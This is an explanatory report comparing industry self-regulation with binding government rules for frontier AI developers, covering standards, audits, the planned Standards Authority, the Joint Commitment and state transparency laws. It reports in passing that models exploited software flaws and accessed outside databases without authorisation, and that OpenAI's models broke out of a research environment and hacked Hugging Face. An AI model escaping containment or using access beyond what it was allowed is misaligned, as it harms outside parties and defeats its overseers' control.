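# Self-regulation or government regulation for frontier AI developers

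## Who can write the rules for frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In late 2026, the best-known members of this small group are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, compete with them. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities can do damage. Models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues recount in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

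Frontier AI developers, governments, or both can write the rules for frontier AI. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Under government regulation, a legislature or public agency writes rules that have the force of law. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules, which a government agency can approve, change or reject. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). AI executives have used FINRA, which polices brokerage firms in the United States, as their example.

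### What a standard contains

A standard specifies in writing what a developer must do or show, such as which tests to run and what results are acceptable. A standard for a dangerous capability usually consists of a test, a threshold, and a duty that applies if a model crosses the threshold.

A hypothetical standard on biological weapons could require the developer to recruit 100 people with no training in biology and give them all the same harmless laboratory procedure, which resembles one step in producing a pathogen. Fifty of them use a version of the new model that does not refuse dangerous questions, and the other fifty use only a search engine. The model counts as dangerous if the people using it succeed at least twice as often as the others. If 22 of the model users and 10 of the searchers finish the procedure, the ratio is 2.2, which is above the threshold. The developer then may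 not release the model until it has installed filters against dangerous questions, outside testers have tried and failed to get around the filters, and the developer has secured its copy of the model against theft.

Nearly every detail here is open to dispute. The model might help biology graduates more than novices, or less. If last year's model was already helpful, using it as the baseline instead of a search engine would give a smaller ratio. If 18 model users had succeeded instead of 22, the ratio would have been 1.8 and the model would have passed. But with groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 1.8 runs from about 0.9 to 3.5, so the model might give no help at all or more than triple the success rate. Whoever writes the standard has to decide in advance who gets the benefit of that doubt.

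Companies already publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Governments can set thresholds as well. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told US agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose, but are not required, to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

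### Four tasks

Any system of rules has to assign four jobs to somebody: writing the rule, checking compliance, punishing breaches and revising the rule.

In the biological example, the writer chooses the doubling. The checker runs the trial, or reviews the developer's records to see whether the developer ran it honestly. A check of a developer's models or conduct by an outside organisation is called a third-party audit. The punisher might fine a company that skipped the trial or released the model anyway, withdraw its certificate, publish the breach or stop the release. The reviser changes the rule when the test stops working. A trial with novices provides little information once all fifty model users succeed, and a new trick may get past filters that worked last year.

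Research on other dangerous industries supports a division of roughly this kind. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined seven US schemes that make companies adopt security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that the schemes depend on requirements, verification, enforcement, and leadership with enough institutional capacity. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. The first three correspond to writing, checking and punishing. Whoever holds any of these tasks will also need capacity, which the study defines as authority, money and expertise. The study does not list revision separately, but it should be a separate task for AI because a test can go out of date between one model and the next.

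BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) criticises the executive order for filling one of the jobs and assuming that the others are taken care of. When a developer shows a model to government testers, both sides learn something about the risks. But the essay argues that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and a way to compare what a company did with what it promised. Its preferred remedy is independent self-regulation by industry. BBB National Programs runs such programmes, so it has an interest in that remedy, but the distinction between review and accountability holds up without it.

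### The range of arrangements

The table shows who would be responsible for each task under six arrangements, ordered roughly from the least government involvement to the most. Proposals vary, so the entries describe the typical form of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Writes the rule | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches | Revises the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | The company | The company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with formal power | The company, at will |
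| Industry body | Member companies together | The body, or auditors it accepts | The body, by publicity or expulsion | Member companies |
| Supervised self-regulation | The industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body, under the agency's eye | The industry body, with the agency behind it | The industry body; the agency can demand changes |
| Private certifiers with a government licence | Government sets goals, certifiers write tests | The certifiers | Certifiers withdraw certificates; government withdraws certifiers' licences | The certifiers, within the goals |
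| Government rules that rely on industry technical standards | Legislature sets duties, a standards body writes the detail | An agency or approved auditors | An agency and the courts | The standards body for detail, the legislature for duties |
| Direct government rules with licensing | Legislature and agency | The agency | The agency, by refusing permission, and the courts | The agency or the legislature |

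A frontier safety framework on its own belongs in the top row. The company can change it in an afternoon, which makes it convenient to tighten but also easy to loosen.

An industry body moves that freedom from the single company to the group. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, modelled on the US regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who say the three companies plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. A body on those terms belongs in the second row of the table, even if it is modelled on the broker regulator, because no government agency could reject its rules.

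Licensed certifiers are the least familiar of the six. The government decides what outcome it wants, for instance that no released model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen, and licenses several private organisations to work out how to test for it. Developers choose and pay their certifier. Competition should produce better and cheaper tests, but it could also produce lenient ones, since a developer would rather hire a certifier that passes its models. The government can withdraw a certifier's licence to counter this.

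Where a law relies on industry technical standards, the legislature writes a short, durable requirement, such as a duty to protect models against theft, and engineers on a standards committee specify the security measures. Such a law often includes a safe harbour, which legally protects companies that follow a recognised standard. Licensed certifiers could offer the same protection. A safe harbour makes a voluntary standard much more attractive to a company that fears lawsuits, but it also makes a badly written standard more harmful, because companies that meet a weak standard are still protected.

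Licensing, as used in the bottom row, means that a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it. The developer therefore bears the burden of any delay in the authority's decision.

The heads of the three leading developers have taken different positions within this range. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts that in the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it opens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of entering the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries as well as companies. The table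 covers arrangements within one country, so Altman's forum has no row.

Mitch and colleagues graded four arrangements for protecting AI models against theft, misuse and compromise. Standards enforced by the government scored high on security and likely compliance but put the most burden on industry. Certification by an industry consortium scored medium-low on security and compliance, and self-regulation with some voluntary help from government scored low on both, but each put little burden on companies. A fourth arrangement, in which developers need an authorisation only if they want federal contracts, scored in between. The grades are the researchers' judgements, drawn from case studies and interviews. Much of the ranking depends on the assumption that if companies are free to leave a scheme, whoever writes its rules will have to keep them lenient enough for companies to stay. Someone who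 thinks that customers, insurers or courts would punish a company for leaving has reason to rank the industry schemes higher.

### A choice about each task

The table suggests that deciding between self-regulation and government regulation involves four separate choices, and actual arrangements combine them differently. Under California's frontier AI law, as Singer and colleagues describe it, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. In Britain, officials help write the practices but do not punish developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute offers to help developers work out good technical practice, which could later feed into formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate anything.

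The formal division of tasks can also mislead. Trump's executive order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, the government used export controls, a power separate from the order's voluntary framework, against Anthropic's latest models because of their cyber abilities. It later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. When Conner wrote it in mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A government in that position can block a release under a rule that only a small circle has read. Blocking a release is the harshest penalty in the table, even though the arrangement is formally one of cooperation with industry.

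As of early December 2026, federal arrangements in the United States are mostly voluntary. Duball describes the country as sticking to a self-regulatory framework (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six companies that signed the September commitment are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). California has a binding transparency law, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models.

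### Where the positions part

According to Axios, the three chief executives all want outsiders to test the most powerful models before public release, and none wants a broad crackdown on AI. They disagree, as do others in the wider debate, about who should have final authority, and the answer depends on several questions of fact.

A developer commits large sums to a model long before release, so it wants to be able to predict which rules will apply when the model is ready. Statutes help because they are public and hard to change, but an agency's use of its discretion under a statute may be as hard to predict as a rival's vote in an industry body. Developers in the United States also face uncertainty about whether federal law will preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one proposal to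 do so, from two members of the House of Representatives.

Speed is another argument for industry standards. Their supporters rely heavily on the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma about evidence, in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. How much this favours industry depends on whether companies revise their standards faster than governments revise their rules, and whether those revisions improve the standards or only make them easier to meet.

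Large developers already employ the lawyers and security staff that certification requires, and most start-ups do not. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern. This can happen to a public agency as well as to an industry body. Whoever writes a standard first also gains a first-mover advantage, because later rules and rivals must adapt to it. If that advantage is large, a modest industry standard in 2027 could shape the law for a decade.

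Finally, the case for leaving the rules to industry is much stronger if companies generally keep voluntary promises even when doing so becomes expensive. It would then matter much less who has the power to punish them. If companies don't keep these promises, a well-written standard with no penalty will fail when a developer has a dangerous model ready and a competitor is about to release one.

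## The case for standards written by industry

The Trump administration, the Cato Institute and several of the largest developers favour standards written by industry, though their positions differ somewhat. President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and prefers that companies police themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is generally wary of new regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first wanted an industry body under federal oversight and now plan one without it. The idea also has some support abroad. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described as in line with the Trump administration's positions.

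The full argument has four steps. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Government agencies cannot pay enough to hire many of the people who have that knowledge. Legislators who act before they understand the technology write their mistakes into law, where they are hard to remove. And an accident at one company hurts all the others, so competitors have a reason to police each other.

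### Who knows enough to write a standard

Duball reports that after meeting AI executives in September 2026, Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because of their complexity. An essay in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, accepts that AI needs regulation but argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out what form it takes. The essay says those behind the disruption from AI will have to do that themselves.

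A developer has unusually good access to its own model. It can compare versions from different stages of training, switch off the model's refusals and read the logs of failed tests. An outside tester often gets a nearly finished model and a few weeks. In a trial like the one with 100 novices, the developer's staff may know that better instructions would have raised the number of successful model users from 18 to 25, and an outsider may not. Britain's AI Security Institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Outsiders seldom see a model at that stage, which strengthens the argument.

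Government salaries make it hard for regulators to close the gap in expertise with AI developers. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times as much. An agency that cannot match those salaries has to rely on what companies tell it or write rules around whatever it can easily measure.

But governments can narrow the knowledge gap. The AI Security Institute, a public body, has spent three years testing and researching frontier models in partnership with companies. Officials can evidently learn a great deal if their government pays for expertise and developers give them access, and a regulator could use what they learn.

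Technical knowledge is also enough to write only part of a standard. A developer's engineers are probably the best people to judge whether a trial measured the model's real ability. But their training doesn't qualify them to judge whether doubling novices' success is an acceptable risk to the public, and their employer loses money if the risk is judged unacceptable. Developers' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to have them help draft the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them set the threshold alone.

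### The danger of legislating too early

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals that a House task force on AI had published in December 2024, according to Duball. Because these were only recommendations, Congress could freely abandon them. If Congress had enacted them, developers might now have to follow rules meant for much weaker models. However, Johnson also blamed the difficulty of reaching consensus, which is a problem with Congress more than with the pace of AI.

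The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the threshold is a worse guide to risk than it was when legislators chose it. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, which makes the problem less serious, but companies must follow the existing one until it does.

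Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice should first succeed in a voluntary setting, so that legislators have evidence that a rule based on it will work and won't backfire. Governments can name the outcome they want and let companies find practical ways to reach it. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, an analysis of comments that the US government received in 2023, similarly treated the voluntary commitments that AI companies had agreed on with President Biden as a sign that self-regulation was viable in a "dynamic and nascent space". The companies had promised independent testing, more sharing of information, and watermarks for AI-generated content, but at that point they had only shown that they were willing to sign.

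Wildeford sees self-regulation as a trial period before law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly called the accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 "a start". But if companies keep their test results to themselves, Congress will learn little from the trial about which practices deserve to become law.

Others reach a similar position because they distrust politicians. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that developers already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. The government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 lends some support to this worry, since an agency that can block a release could do so for political reasons. But Gadinis is arguing for independence, and a body funded and run by the largest developers would have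 to show that it was independent of them too.

### Why rivals might police each other

In 2026, a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, showed how one company's accident can affect other AI developers. OpenAI faces a class action over the breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. Duball traces the latest push for AI safety to the breach, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were soon at the White House with OpenAI to discuss how to control their models.

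A simple calculation shows how this could make rivals cooperate. Suppose three developers each run a 5 per cent risk of a serious accident every year. Stricter testing would cut the risk to 3 per cent, but the delay to releases would cost each company $1 billion a year. An accident costs the company responsible $30 billion. It also costs each of the other two $20 billion, because customers grow nervous and governments clamp down on the whole industry.

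A company that adopts the tests alone pays $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $600 million (2 per cent of $30 billion), so it has no financial reason to adopt them. If all three companies adopt them, each also gains $400 million from each of its two safer rivals. Its total benefit is then $1.4 billion, which is $400 million more than it pays.

However, a company would gain even more by quietly dropping the tests while the others keep them, since it would still get $800 million from its rivals' caution and pay nothing. The three companies have good reason to agree on a standard, but they also need a way to catch and penalise whoever breaks it. American nuclear operators, who have long reviewed each other's plants, faced a similar problem.

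Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead. Thomas concludes that companies should write binding rules for one another under government oversight, because weaker arrangements fail under competition. The Hugging Face breach suggests that fear of a shared loss does not always make companies careful. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier.

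If the companies can prevent cheating, supporters also expect practical gains. Developers could predict the rules because they would have written them. A technical committee could replace an outdated test within weeks, without waiting for a legislature. One shared set of tests would also cost less than meeting separate demands from federal agencies and several states.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority

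The industry already has a joint body for technical work, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance and research on managing the risks of frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares ways of deciding when a model has become a biological danger. One is to count the computation used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. Another is to assess how much the model would contribute in a specific scenario, such as a non-expert trying to make a bioweapon, as in the trial with 100 novices. This approach comes closer to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. A third option is to set a maximum level of risk, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. This measures risk directly,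 but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published a month later, covers safeguards such as filters. To test a safeguard, a developer can ask its own safety team or outside experts to attack it, pay members of the public for reporting flaws, or run exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Some developers have also begun to borrow from the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Other industries have used safety cases for years.

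A legislature would struggle to produce this kind of detail, so it is good evidence for the information argument. The forum's publications help careful companies, but they put little pressure on careless ones, because a comparison of thresholds leaves each developer free to pick the one that suits it.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce any of this. The three companies tentatively chose the name, and their working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. In late September 2026 the body was still only a plan. Meta and xAI are not among its sponsors.

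The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, much like the arrangement Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies' preference weakens the argument that oversight would ruin an industry standard, since they would have been subject to it themselves. They may also have had commercial reasons. A federal mandate could have forced reluctant rivals to join, and it might have given members some protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

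Without a mandate, the Standards Authority would be only partly comparable to FINRA. A US brokerage firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, but a developer expelled by the Standards Authority could keep releasing models.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord, at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models. The accord's central principle, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

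Under the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and it ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
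2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Listed companies guard against false accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But a financial auditor checks the books against accounting rules that the company did not write. An auditor under the Joint Commitment checks whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company itself. The four points set no tests or thresholds, so a developer with lax controls could pass its audit if those controls worked as planned.

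The Standards Authority could fill this gap if it launches. It would supply common tests for auditors and decide who is competent to apply them. But the deadline for hiring auditors is the end of the year, so the first ones will probably start work before these tests exist.

The accord also has no penalties. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers, but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. A supporter could answer that a breach would be more embarrassing because named executives signed the accord in public, and harder to hide inside the company because their directors will receive the audit reports. A developer that promises controls and then fails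 to run them may also face claims that it deceived its customers. The signatories left open the possibility of Congress later turning the accord into law.

In the Cato Institute's response, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. In August, he had been much more critical of the government's unpublished framework for testing models before release. In objections quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he asked how the public could know that a model was free of serious faults if only the companies under evaluation knew what the government had evaluated. He also asked whether a developer would still be liable for damage if its safety assessment contained a false claim and the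 government approved the model anyway.

Both questions apply to the Joint Commitment with small changes. The auditors report to the company's directors, so the public learns their findings only if somebody publishes them. Londoño complained about secrecy in August, and secrecy by a company is no better for the public. A court may also have to decide whether a clean audit helps a developer sued after an accident.

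### Companies that do not sign

A voluntary standard binds only the companies that accept it, which is an objection to all of these schemes. Supporters can reply that very few companies can train a frontier model, so a standard that a handful of them sign would apply to the source of most of the danger.

This is a fairly good reply within the United States. The Joint Commitment covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft has not signed it, but *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in December 2026 Microsoft joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others in signing the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted these ten principles for responsible AI development after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting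 in Scotland. Companies seem willing to sign general statements like these, but the Standards Authority, which would set specific tests, has only three sponsors so far.

The reply is much weaker when China is taken into account. No Chinese company signed the Joint Commitment, and Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American models by some months. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

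Suppose a signatory's model crosses a threshold for biological danger in January, and the company installs strong filters before releasing it. In July, a company outside the accord publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The standard has delayed the danger by six months. That delay is useful, especially to software companies, which can repair flaws before attackers find them. It's less useful against a new pathogen, since a vaccine may take longer than six months to develop and distribute. The few companies at the frontier can influence when a dangerous ability first appears, but they have little control over how far it spreads afterwards.

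Price competition makes it harder for the signatories to hold to a strict standard. As the White House met AI companies in August 2026 to discuss its testing framework, Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, described cheap Chinese AI as a looming security risk. If a strict standard delays American models or raises their prices, some customers will switch to models that no American standard covers. Members of an industry body would know this when they voted on how strict the standard should be.

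Neither an American industry standard nor an American law would bind a laboratory in Beijing, but governments have tools that an industry body lacks. They can restrict the export of advanced chips, keep a foreign model out of public contracts and negotiate with the Chinese government. They can also bind domestic companies that refuse to join an industry body. An American start-up that declined to join the Standards Authority could publish the weights of a dangerous model without breaking any of the Authority's rules, whereas a statute could forbid the release.

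## The case for binding government rules

The main argument for binding rules is that they apply even to developers that would never have agreed to them. Supporters include Dario Amodei, whose company would have to follow them, as well as legislators in several US states and advocacy groups in Washington. They argue that AI accidents can hurt people who never dealt with the company responsible, and that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. In their view, only a public authority can bind every developer, block a dangerous release and answer to voters for doing so.

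### Harm to people who are not customers

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested those models. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on someone outside the transaction, an externality. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's mistakes can switch to another company, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic that began with a model's advice may never have used a chatbot and has no such leverage over the developer.

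An industry body might not solve this problem, because it has a financial reason to prevent the harm its members do to each other but much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else. In the earlier example of three developers, stricter tests cost each company $1 billion a year and cut its yearly risk of an accident by 2 percentage points. If all three adopted them, each saved $1.4 billion a year. Now suppose the tests cost each company $2 billion a year, and an accident also does $200 billion of damage to the public. If all three adopted the tests, each would lose $600 million a year, so all three would vote against them. But each company's tests would save the public an expected $4 billion a year (2 per cent of $200 billion), twice what they cost.

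Lawsuits can correct part of this problem. A developer that expected to pay the full $200 billion would want the tests. However, few companies could pay that much, and once the damages exceed what a company is worth, any further harm costs its owners nothing. Victims would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, which is difficult when a criminal chose to misuse it and may have had other sources of information.

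The argument is much weaker for everyday harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the victim is usually a customer, who can complain, leave or sue. The argument therefore supports binding rules on catastrophic risks more strongly than rules on everything AI companies do.

### The race between two developers

Competition can make developers careless even if they would all prefer to be careful. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. In each cell of the table, the first number is developer A's gain and the second is developer B's.

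| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If B is careful, A gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore rush and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been careful.

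Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that rushes.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is hasty | 2, 0 | -1, -1 |

If B is careful, A now gets 3 for being careful and 2 for being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 0 for being careful and −1 for being hasty. Each company does better by being careful whatever the other does, so both are careful and neither incurs the penalty. The rule makes both better off, which is why a developer might ask for government regulation. Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee while rivals pressed ahead fits the first table.

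An industry body could also impose a penalty, but a member could avoid a fine by leaving. The real penalty would then be whatever the company lost by leaving, such as the trust of its customers. A company gains 1 from haste in this game, so it would still benefit from haste if it lost less than 1 by leaving.

The model assumes that the regulator catches every hasty company. If it catches only 40 per cent of them, the average penalty falls from 2 to 0.8, and companies again do better by being hasty. The regulator would then need a penalty above 2.5, or better inspectors. The model also assumes that everybody knows what precautions a careful company should take. If the required tests miss the real danger, companies will spend money on them without making the public safer.

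A rule that binds only domestic companies can leave them worse off than no rule, unless the government can also put pressure on foreign rivals or reach an agreement with their governments. Suppose the penalty applies to A but not to B, which is based abroad. B still does better by rushing, so it rushes. A then chooses care, because 0 is better than -1, and B gets 4. Without any penalty, each would have got 1.

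The game also has only one round, whereas real developers release models every few months. A company that expects to face the same rivals again may choose not to rush for fear that they will retaliate. Voluntary cooperation therefore has a better chance than the table suggests, but only if rivals can see who rushed.

### Authority and public consent

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, accepts that private organisations may one day take over much of the checking of models, but says they would need government approval and the government would have to keep the power to act when they fail. "No arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for that authority," the group argues. A developer could ignore a private evaluator, just as it could ignore the planned Standards Authority.

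Many Americans seem to want government rules. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. Both polls predate the Hugging Face breach, so opinion may have changed since.

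Gallup's question is more informative because it mentions a tradeoff, slower development. Few people would say they oppose safety if it had no downside. But respondents didn't learn how much slower development would be, or what they might miss as a result. Neither question asked them to compare a licensing agency with an industry body under government supervision, and most people have probably never considered that choice. The polls are good evidence that the public wants somebody to enforce rules on AI, but weak evidence for any particular way of doing it.

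Popularity is also different from legitimacy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, defines a decision as legitimate if it can be justified by reasons accessible to the people it binds. A popular agency could still block a model for bad reasons. The paper sets three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, faces questions from Congress and can recall products. An industry body could publish its reasons too, but if elected politicians didn't oversee it, voters couldn't use elections to change its oversight.

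### Why transparency laws came first

In 2025, Anthropic mainly supported laws that made developers more transparent, not laws that let a government block models. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the biggest risks. Under Anthropic's own voluntary policy, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, and a law would have been harder to correct.

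Amodei therefore wanted laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write narrower and better rules. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed such a law, which would have required the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing their models' risks. Anthropic later supported the bills in California, New York and Illinois.

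The three state laws are very similar. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

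Each large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

California's SB 53 came first, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and in effect from 1 January 2026. The legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also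 protects employees who report dangers. By January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also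 creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements without a new law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MeriTalk SLG reports that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with sensitive passages removed, within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only audit requirement in any American AI law.

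The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties until formal technical standards are ready. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's approach also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

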